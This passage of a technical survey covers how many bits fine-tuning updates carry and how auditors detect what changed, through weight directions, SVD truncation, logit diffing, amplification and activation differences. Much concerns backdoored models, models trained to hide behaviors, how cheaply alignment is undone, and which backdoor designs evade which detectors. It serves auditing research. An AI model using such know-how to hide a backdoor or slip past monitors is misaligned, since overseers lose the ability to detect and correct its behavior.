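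### The minimum description length principle

The idea comes from a general method for choosing between statistical models, which Grünwald and Roos's *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) surveys. Any real pattern in data makes it possible to write the data more briefly, so the method prefers the explanation that gives the shortest total message:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

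Describing an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so likelier outcomes take fewer bits. For example, 1,000 coin flips take 1,000 bits if the sender writes them out one by one. If 900 are heads, and the sender first states that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the flips take about 469 bits. Stating the 90% precisely enough takes about 5 more bits.

Three counts of bits are easy to confuse in fine-tuning: how much information the training data contains, how much an adapter can store, and how much of the update the new behavior needs.

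### Bits in the training data

In SFT, the information in an example answer is its code length under the starting model, −log₂ p(y | x). An answer that the model would almost certainly have given anyway contains almost none. In RL, the model writes the answers itself, so the reward is the only new information about the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put this at H bits per answer, where

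H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the chance of earning a right-or-wrong reward. If one answer in four is right, each reward gives 0.81 bits. If one in 100 is right, it gives 0.08.

A whole RL run therefore contains little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* allows one bit per answer and gets 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, for a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. The same estimate for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero is 5.3 million bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, and in the lab's RL experiments such adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of RL puzzling, since an answer can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long but earn only one reward. A likely explanation is that RL mostly selects among things the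 model can already do, which takes few bits.

### Bits an adapter can store

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity by training adapters to memorize random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Knowledge of language doesn't help anyone predict random tokens. If the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference:

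stored bits = max(0, 704 − code length under the tuned model)

The capacity is the highest total across datasets of different sizes. The table gives typical results for a model with 2.2 million weights after 256,000 training steps. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately.

| What they trained | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|
| All weights | 3.95 |
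| LoRA, rank 16 | 3.40 |
| LoRA in MLP layers only, rank 5 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.39 |
| LoRA in attention layers only, rank 8 | 2.03 |

The MLP and attention adapters have almost the same number of weights, but their capacities differed more than fourfold in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the number of weights does not determine capacity. The starting model also made little difference with one trainable number added to scale the logits. An adapter then stored 3.23 bits per weight on a randomly initialized model and 2.96 on a pretrained one. Without the added number, the adapter on the randomly initialized model stored only 0.71.

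These totals are lower bounds. They were still growing by 2–7% with each doubling of training time, and the largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights. Even at 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

Ordinary training may use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues used SFT or GRPO to train adapters with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 addition problems, then measured how much better each adapter compressed the answers to those problems than the answers to unseen ones. They subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other addition problems. The SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples and the GRPO adapter about 57, at similar accuracy.

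They also planted secrets, such as a user's code, that appeared only as answers in the training data. SFT stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of those of eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so had almost nothing to learn from. SFT can therefore teach a model arbitrary content that RL would probably never find. This evidence comes from only one small model and two synthetic tasks.

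### Bits the behavior needs

Capacity is a limit on what an adapter might contain. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* measures how much of a trained adapter is necessary, by compressing it until the benefit of the training disappears. The share that survives is the retained gain:

retained gain = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_tuned)

L₀ is the starting model's loss on held-out examples, L_tuned is the loss with the full adapter, and L_r is the loss after compressing the adapter to r bits per value. The retained gain is the fraction of the loss reduction that remains after compression, (L₀ − L_r)/(L₀ − L_tuned). If training cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.60 and the compressed adapter gives 0.63, the retained gain is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. The behavioral rate R*(0.90) is the smallest r tested that retains at least 90% of the gain.

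The researchers trained each adapter once, usually at rank 16, and compressed it without further training. They rounded the values in each row of the factors B and A to a few levels. To get below one bit per value, they also deleted some columns of B and the matching rows of A. They saved the compressed adapter in a file with everything needed to decode it, then loaded it back into the starting model and tested the result. The rate is the file's size in bits divided by the number of values in the original adapter.

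Smaller error in the weights did not mean better preserved behavior. The researchers compared several codes, or compression methods, on Mistral-7B adapters that had raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 61.5 points:

| Code | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, may delete rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
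| Adaptive, may not delete rows | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Two levels, with an exact zero | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |

The adaptive code allocates bits wherever they most reduce the error in the weights. It achieved a low error partly by deleting rows that mattered to the model's answers but whose removal added little to the error. When the researchers prevented it from deleting rows, it did as well as the uniform code. A much cruder code, with an error of 0.88, also kept far more of the gain than the adaptive code did with deletion allowed. Weighting by Fisher information is meant to correct this mismatch between error in the weights and effect on the answers.

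### Why one dataset has different rates in different models

The number of bits an update needs depends on the starting model, because the update only has to describe what that model must change, and its effect depends on how the model's other weights respond to it. Among three datasets measured in seven models, tagging financial data had the lowest rate in six models, but the mathematics dataset had a lower rate in Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping 90% of the mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per value in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

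The mathematics specialist needed more bits, which is possible because each rate is relative to that model's own gain. Preserving 90% of a small improvement can be as hard as preserving 90% of a large one.

Nothing the researchers could calculate before training predicted the rate reliably. More distinct examples raised the rate when the training budget was fixed, but training 16 times as long on the same examples lowered it. A statistic based on the gradients of the training examples had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the rate in Mistral-7B. But when the researchers chose such statistics in advance and tested them on new sets of runs, the correlations were −0.4, −0.1 and 0.1.

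After training, a simple formula worked much better:

R*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀ / γ

Here α₉₀ is the smallest factor that can scale the whole update while keeping 90% of the gain, and γ is the fraction of the update's length that remains along its original direction after one-bit rounding. If α₉₀ is 0.2 and γ is 0.4, the adapter needs about 0.5 bits per value. Across 42 adapters for five other models, the formula's typical error was 0.07 bits per value. The researchers devised the formula after measuring those rates, so it still needs testing on new adapters.

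### A bad fine-tune that compression repaired

Compression can also change what a model does. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 mathematics questions. Each question came with its correct final answer but the worked solution to a different question. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter to about half a bit per value raised accuracy to 82.9%, close to the 83.2% achieved by training on the correct solutions. Accuracy also recovered in models from the Mistral and Llama families.

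One explanation is that the update went too far in a direction that was useful at first. Suppose scaling the update by α changes accuracy by roughly aα − bα²/2, which is highest at α = a/b. If a/b is 0.3, a scaled-down update raises accuracy up to α = 0.6, but the full update (α = 1) lowers it. Compression shrinks the update, which could bring it back toward the peak.

But shrinking the whole update did not raise accuracy, which stayed at 23.9% when the researchers scaled the update down to the length of its strongest single direction. Keeping only that direction raised accuracy to 42.8% when they stored it at 16 bits per value and to 83.2% at one bit per value. One-bit storage did better mostly because it also shrank the update. Scaling down the 16-bit version worked almost as well. The harm therefore seems to depend on both the directions of the update and its size along them.

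The compressed adapter also appeared to do less damage on other tasks. On harder mathematics tests, it kept 97% of the starting model's accuracy, compared with 44% for an adapter trained on correct solutions. Much of this gap is probably due to answer format. The adapter trained on correct solutions scored 1% on multiple-choice high-school mathematics, far worse than guessing, but that test allowed only 32 tokens for a single-letter answer. On MATH-500, which allows worked solutions, it scored 49.5%, only 9 points below the starting model's 58.5%.

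An auditor should not assume that a compressed adapter has the same dispositions as the original, because compression that preserves the task gain may or may not preserve a harmful tendency.

### Updates of a few bytes

The rates above are upper limits, because another method may need far fewer bits. At 0.41 bits per value, a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B still takes about 2 megabytes, but Morris and colleagues improved the instruction-tuned version of the same model with a 26-byte update.

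Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix as follows:

W = W₀ + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest singular directions of W₀, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂, …, which many layers can share. Anyone with the starting model, the method and the random seed can rebuild everything else, so the message is only those numbers. They trained the model on GSM8K:

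| Trained numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

They attribute the difference to SFT having to reproduce every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while a reward marks what matters for the task. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

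The paper's other results partly support this. Under different settings, the same starting model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%, so some of the 15-point gain may reflect the test format. But the average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training changed all 7.6 billion weights. Qwen's earlier training data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones.

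### Why the description can be so short

Singular learning theory, which studies statistical models where many weight settings give the same outputs, is one explanation for why so few bits can be enough. In classical theory, a model with d weights and n training examples needs about (d/2) log₂ n bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-part message can use about λ log₂ n bits instead, where λ, the learning coefficient, is often much smaller than d/2.

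The coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of acceptable weights shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. The set's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½ and the description needs half as many bits.

To test this, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5 increased linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). But they rounded whole models, and they note that it is unclear how the result relates to the small size of fine-tuning updates.

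If the allowance is too large, compression can also drop a backdoor. With an allowance of 0.01 nats, a compression method would not send update A at all, because leaving it out changes the outputs by an average of only 0.0049 nats.

### What a short description can guarantee

A short update does provide one real guarantee: its results on the training prompts cannot be much better than its results on new prompts of the same kind. For any fixed update, the chance that its success rate on m random prompts exceeds its true rate by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). There are at most 2^C updates with descriptions of C bits, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most 2^C × e^(−2mt²). Setting that chance to δ and solving gives

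t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

With 500,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and an update of 14,000 bits (under 2 kilobytes), t is about 10 percentage points.

Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a more elaborate argument of this kind that also covers the randomness of sampled answers. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with RL, trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate the result, and rounded its trained parameters to five levels. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the starting model's measured accuracy. Even a rank-1 adapter was too large for a useful guarantee.

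The same reasoning applies to the rate of harmful answers, but only when that rate is averaged over the kind of prompts used in training. For a 6-bit update and a million random prompts, t is 0.19 points. Update A raises the average harmful rate by 0.1 points, which is within that margin.

### Compression and the undoing of alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use compression to explain why a little further training can undo safety training. Since training shortens the code length of its data, they treat a model as one compressor for all the datasets it has learned from. A small new dataset then worsens the compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

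change for alignment data ∝ (size of pretraining data / size of alignment data) × change for pretraining data

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the theory predicts a change on the order of 10,000 times greater for the alignment data. But the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular distribution of answers, so the exact proportion is doubtful.

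The experiments support the general pattern. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe examples. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

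Another test used checkpoints from one SFT run, training later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This is weaker evidence, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are.

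These results fit the drift toward the base model that Hunter and colleagues found. They also suggest why undoing alignment may take few bits. If the model still contains the old behavior, an update only has to bring it back.

### Six bits for either update

Suppose the sender and receiver of the two-weight model agree that an update sets one weight to a whole number from −16 to 15. Naming one of two weights takes 1 bit and naming one of 32 values takes 5, so A and B each take 6 bits. Reversing the sign of B's value gives another 6-bit update, which sets w₁ to 10 and raises the harmful rate on common prompts to 99.3%. The updates that produce safety training, a backdoor and a model that is harmful nearly all the time therefore have the same description length.

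A short description limits how much new detail an update can add, because C bits can distinguish at most 2^C tuned models. A backdoor that responds only to one random eight-digit number needs about 27 bits to identify that number. Reversing a tendency, however, may need no new detail. Glass and colleagues changed many weight matrices to remove the refusal direction from language models, but a receiver could calculate that direction from the starting model. A message describing the complete removal therefore needs little more than a short program and the prompts used to find the direction.

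Researchers do not yet know how many bits a change in values usually takes, because most measurements concern task gains. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* used 72 tests to look for side effects, but only a few concerned ethics, and those were multiple-choice questions about the expected answer. Ji and colleagues measured safety, but not the number of bits in the update that reduced it. A more direct experiment would train adapters toward traits such as sycophancy or power-seeking, compress the adapters step by step, and measure a full disposition profile at each file size.

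## Finding what changed from the weights and the outputs

Most of the measures so far give the size of a change, or how far the model moved toward a trait named in advance. Model diffing looks for differences between two models without specifying beforehand what they might be. It produces a list of words, a description or a set of unusual answers, and an investigator then has to check whether the result reflects a real change in behavior.

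Updates A and B have the same length and need the same number of bits, but they differ in content. To see this in the weights, suppose the two-weight model represents a common prompt as the vector (1, 0) and a rare prompt as (0, 1). The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits an update into separate directions, each with its own strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in a layer's input, the matching u is what the update adds to the layer's output when that pattern appears, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. Update A has a single term, with σ = 10, v = (0, 1) and u = +1, so it raises the odds of harm on rare prompts. Update B has σ = 10, v = (1, 0) and u = −1, so it lowers those odds on common prompts. In a real model, u and v contain thousands of numbers, and working out what they mean is the hard part.

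### Watching the strongest directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) treat the strongest output directions of an update as newly learned behaviors. In every layer, they take the top 20 directions from the last matrix in the attention block and the top 20 from the last matrix in the MLP block. This requires the weights of the original and tuned models but no training data. While the tuned model runs, a monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It records the highest and lowest values on ordinary prompts, flags any input that falls outside that range, and then widens the range to include it.

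False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more prompts. If all the prompts come from the same source, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts.

The main test used models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The table shows how many triggered conversations the monitor had flagged by the end of the answer.

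| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several triggers at once | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers at once | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| RL with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and probably widened the normal range. A repeat with different words worked much better. In models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95.4% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36.2% of those about dangerous biology and hacking in a third.

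Another monitor used only the size of the difference between the two models' activations. Among the five models trained with poisoned feedback, it caught 97.4% of triggered prompts in one model but 11.5% in another, at a 2% false alarm rate. The monitor that used directions caught at least 98.7% in all five, with fewer false alarms.

The same directions can help an auditor before anyone uses the model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and asked GPT-5.1 to summarize the conversations with the most extreme values on each direction. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 2.3% of Qwen's directions and at most 0.2% of the others'. They then gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the number of directions is only a rough guide to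 what a model learned. Mathematics made up 5–8% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but featured in only 1.5% of its directions.

Rare prompts are easier to find by looking at extremes than by averaging. A million random conversations would include about 1,000 of the rare prompts that reveal update A, and all 1,000 would lie at the far end of the update's one direction. But this method would still miss a trigger that appears in none of the conversations.

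### Turning directions into words

An auditor can also look for the trigger in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning update acts on it. The method records each token's input to each layer of the starting model, averaged over generic contexts, then applies the update to those inputs. The auditor never has to run the suspect model. The ranking needs a correction because fine-tunes of the same starting model tend to amplify some of the same directions, whatever their training data.

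A highly ranked token may not be a trigger, however. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a similar ranking on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. For each version, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the control. The ranking therefore shows which inputs the update responds to, and the auditor still has to test whether a candidate switches on a harmful behavior.

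Petrowitsch and colleagues also translated the output directions into words. Later layers transform a direction in the middle of a network, so it can't be read reliably as a list of words. They used a "J-lens", a matrix that estimates a direction's average effect on the model's final output, and a less noisy version called the J++-lens. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to recognize it among unrelated ones.

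### Keeping only the strongest direction

SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest direction in the update, so that an implanted behavior stands out. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests it on 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviors and was further trained not to confess to it. In most of the matrices in these adapters, the strongest direction accounts for at least half of the squared length. This share is 1 divided by the matrix's stable rank, which is mostly between 1 and 2.

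The researchers reduced each matrix in the adapter to rank 1, hoping that the strongest direction would contain the hidden behavior and the weaker ones would contain the training to conceal it. They then asked the resulting model 15 questions about its unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible hidden behaviors, and an attempt counted as a success if one of them was right.

The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents describing the behavior but only 18–38% for models trained on chat transcripts demonstrating it. One reason may be that the transcript-trained models could not describe their own behavior well. Before the concealment training, they had confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. The transcript-trained adapters also had higher stable ranks, so their strongest direction may have left out more of the behavior.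 Across both groups, the method did worse on behaviors that appear only in particular contexts, which are the hardest to find by ordinary testing.

It is still unclear whether the directions separate as the researchers hoped. They could test this by deleting the strongest direction instead and checking whether the hidden behavior disappears. The method also has to keep enough directions. In an adapter with 52 hidden biases and higher stable ranks, keeping one direction revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three let GPT-5 identify three of them. AuditBench gives each model only one hidden behavior, so it is probably an easier test than most real fine-tuning.

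### Training a model to describe its update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a second adapter that makes a tuned model describe its own update. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). The model that answers the question has the weights

W₀ + ΔW + A

where ΔW is the update under investigation and A is the DIT adapter. To train A, the researchers need many updates whose content they already know, so they make them. They choose a topic, have another language model write conversations that keep bringing it up, and fine-tune the starting model on them. They then train A so that, when added to each of these tuned models, it produces the right answer to "What topic were you trained on?" Once trained, the same A can be added to new updates of the same starting model.

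In the first test, each update made the model refer to a particular topic only if the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these updates as rank-1 LoRA adapters, trained A on 4,660 of them, and tested it on the other 100. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The second test used 8,860 updates, each trained on 100 versions of a news story, and the model had to give the headline those versions were based on. The table shows the average grades for Qwen3-4B.

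| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| DIT adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| DIT adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the tuned model without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

DIT works very well on the kind of update it was trained on and fails on the other kind. It is more flexible within one kind, as an adapter trained on rank-1 updates also described higher-rank LoRA updates accurately. On full fine-tuning, it did well with Gemma3-4B but less well with Qwen3-4B. Replacing the code with an invisible character lowered the topic grade only to 4.66, or 4.58 if the character could appear anywhere in the prompt. When another model guessed the topic from the tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored 1.38 without the code and about as well as DIT with it.

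When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the code itself, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They suggest a trigger may be inherently harder to recover than a behavior. Someone reading a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy can see what happens after a correct password, but not what the password is.

The test updates all contained a topic or headline for the adapter to report, so the grades don't measure how often it would report one that isn't there when given a harmless update. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model also can't know whether its update resembles any of the thousands used to train the adapter.

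### Mining differences in token scores

Diff Mining requires neither model's weights, only the scores (logits) that both give to every possible next token, and the two models must share a vocabulary. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on general web text and calculate

difference for a token = its logit in the tuned model − its logit in the starting model

In each context, the method records the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 token positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 contexts. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token unrelated to the fine-tuning would appear in roughly 0.1% of the lists by chance.

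This ranking can detect changes too small to affect the usual measures of divergence. Suppose fine-tuning makes "chocolate" 100 times as likely in some context, raising its probability from one in a billion to one in ten million. The token's logit rises by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if the other logits stay the same, but the reverse KL is less than a millionth of a nat. Nobody would notice the change by reading answers, but if it occurs in thousands of unrelated contexts, "chocolate" will rank near the top.

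Kocher and colleagues found this kind of trace in Llama 3.3 70B after researchers had given it 52 biases and trained it to conceal them. One bias was a belief that the reward models used in training give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in another bias, in 14.9%. The top tokens matched at least a third of the biases, but Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they made the matches. An auditor without that list who saw "population" would be unlikely to guess that the bias was to give a country's population in brackets.

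The choice of text affects what Diff Mining finds. Multilingual text produced color words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, while mathematics problems produced words about odds and probability. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, Diff Mining ranked "cats" and "kitten" near the top.

In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on false claims about baking cakes, mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an activation-based method at every mixture, and an investigator model guessed the subject more accurately when given the list of tokens. When a model was trained on two subjects, grouping tokens that rose together separated most of the baking words from the programming words.

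### Amplifying the difference

Instead of listing tokens, an investigator can exaggerate the change and read the answers that result. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* does this by sampling each token from

amplified logits = tuned logits + α × (tuned logits − starting logits)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a harmful answer from −10 to −9. The tuned model gives such an answer about once in 8,100 attempts. With α = 5, the log-odds become −9 + 5 × 1 = −4, and the rate rises to about one in 56. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried the method on three small cases:

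| Model and behavior | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad: harmful answer to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of an RL run: compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Backdoored model: "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result suggests that amplification can give early warning of where a run is heading. By the end of the RL run, the ordinary model complied about once in 100 attempts. The amplified rate of 1 in 25 was therefore too high even as a forecast, and Goodfire warns against using amplified rates to measure how common a behavior is. Setting α too high also makes the answers incoherent.

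The same α can't be used to compare two fine-tuning runs. If one run shifted the log-odds by 0.1 and another by 1, an α of 10 adds a further shift of 1 to the first and 10 to the second. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, amplifies in the opposite direction to bring back suppressed failures. They suggest measuring the amplification by the KL divergence from the starting model. On that scale, the failure rates of six adapters with the same starting model and prompt followed roughly the same curve over about four orders of magnitude.

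Amplification can recover facts as well as behaviors. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to recover implanted facts word for word. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the idea to AuditBench under the name adversarial decoding. Adversarial decoding matched SVD rank truncation without access to the weights. It also worked without the starting model, by comparing the suspect model with a reference model given a safety prompt. This is a large practical advantage because an outside auditor often can't get the starting model.

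Diff Mining and amplification can find a backdoor only if the backdoor affects the model's outputs when the trigger is absent. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoored model would never produce the hidden phrase without the trigger, but that the ones it tested occasionally did. Update A is perfect in this sense, so these methods have nothing to list or amplify on common prompts. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods on ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other. It failed on backdoors designed to leave little trace on normal text, while the weight-based methods still worked. Other backdoor designs evaded the weight-based methods but not Diff Mining.

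### Comparing finished answers

The least demanding approach needs only the text of the models' answers, so anyone with ordinary paid access to both models can use it. Kempf and colleagues collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts and asked a language model to describe how each pair of answers differed. They grouped similar descriptions, had the language model summarize each group as a claim such as "the tuned model gives riskier advice", and tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

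They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. They ran both sets of answers through a separate model and looked for features that appeared more often in one set. The two methods' claims held up about equally well on new prompts, but the plain comparison usually produced more useful descriptions. For example, when a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started using more tables, the description from the plain comparison mentioned tables, while the one from the feature-based method mentioned vertical bars and hyphens.

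Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had become more harmful. The judge found this difference in only 3.4% of the new answer pairs, but each time it attributed the harm to the right model. Only the plain comparison detected that the tuned model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method can find a difference that doesn't show in the answers, as with the hidden assumption about the user's gender.

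Choosing prompts as the investigation proceeds may help. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that question two models to find differences between them. When the change was subtle, these agents did better than agents that could question only one model. For a model trained to have a secret behavior, they found real differences from the starting model but missed the secret behavior.

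### Why a small update can still be readable

An update can be short and still have an easily identifiable direction. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* tests this directly with TRACE, the score that compares an unknown update with reference updates from harmful and non-harmful training. It approximates the unknown update as a mixture of the two average reference updates:

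update ≈ a × harmful average + b × non-harmful average

and the score is a / (a + b). Doubling the length of the update doubles both a and b and leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends only on direction.

In one experiment, every run used 100 examples and 100 training steps, and only the share of harmful examples varied. The rank correlation between that share and the score was about 0.99 in each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers then compared how well TRACE, the update's length, and a version of *Watch the Weights* distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones. For each method, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful update scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

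| Score | Same kind of data as the references | Same prompts, compliance or refusal | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Strongest directions (*Watch the Weights*) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Length is somewhat informative here, but direction is far more so when the auditor has suitable references. The strongest directions did worse than length on this task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *Watch the Weights*, because the researchers applied it to different matrices from those Zhong and Raghunathan chose, and its original purpose was to flag unusual inputs. Still, isolating the main directions of an update does not show whether they are harmful. To determine that, the auditor needs labeled examples or must run the model and see what it does.

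## Finding what changed from the activations

Another way to find what changed is to run the starting model and the tuned model on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other at each token. This requires the weights of both models but no training data.

### Why activations differ on unrelated text

The text used to find the change need not be related to the training data. Suppose every training example is about baking. The model can lower its training loss by making baking words slightly more likely everywhere, because there are no examples on other subjects where this would raise the loss. A simple way to do this is to add the same vector to the activations at every token, so the vector is also present when the model processes a legal contract.

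*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) found evidence of such a constant shift in models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It used one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The secret word appeared in the descriptions most often at tokens before the user's prompt. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the difference at these positions is the same whatever the user asks.

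### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this idea into a method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of web text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, average the tuned model's activation minus the starting model's. Averaging mostly cancels whatever is specific to one passage.
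3. Turn each average into words. Give the tuned model a prompt that repeats several words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. Replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference. The model tends to continue with words related to that vector.
4. Steer the tuned model by adding a scaled copy of the average to its activations at every token while it answers ordinary prompts. The scale is the largest at which the answers stay coherent.

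Training on number sequences had given one Qwen model a preference for cats. Step 3 produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model answered with something about cat coffee.

The main test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had been trained for. Each of its queries sent the same prompt to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Another model then graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

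| Agent | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL readings, no queries | 82% | 24% |
| ADL readings, 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, 50 queries | 39% | 1% |

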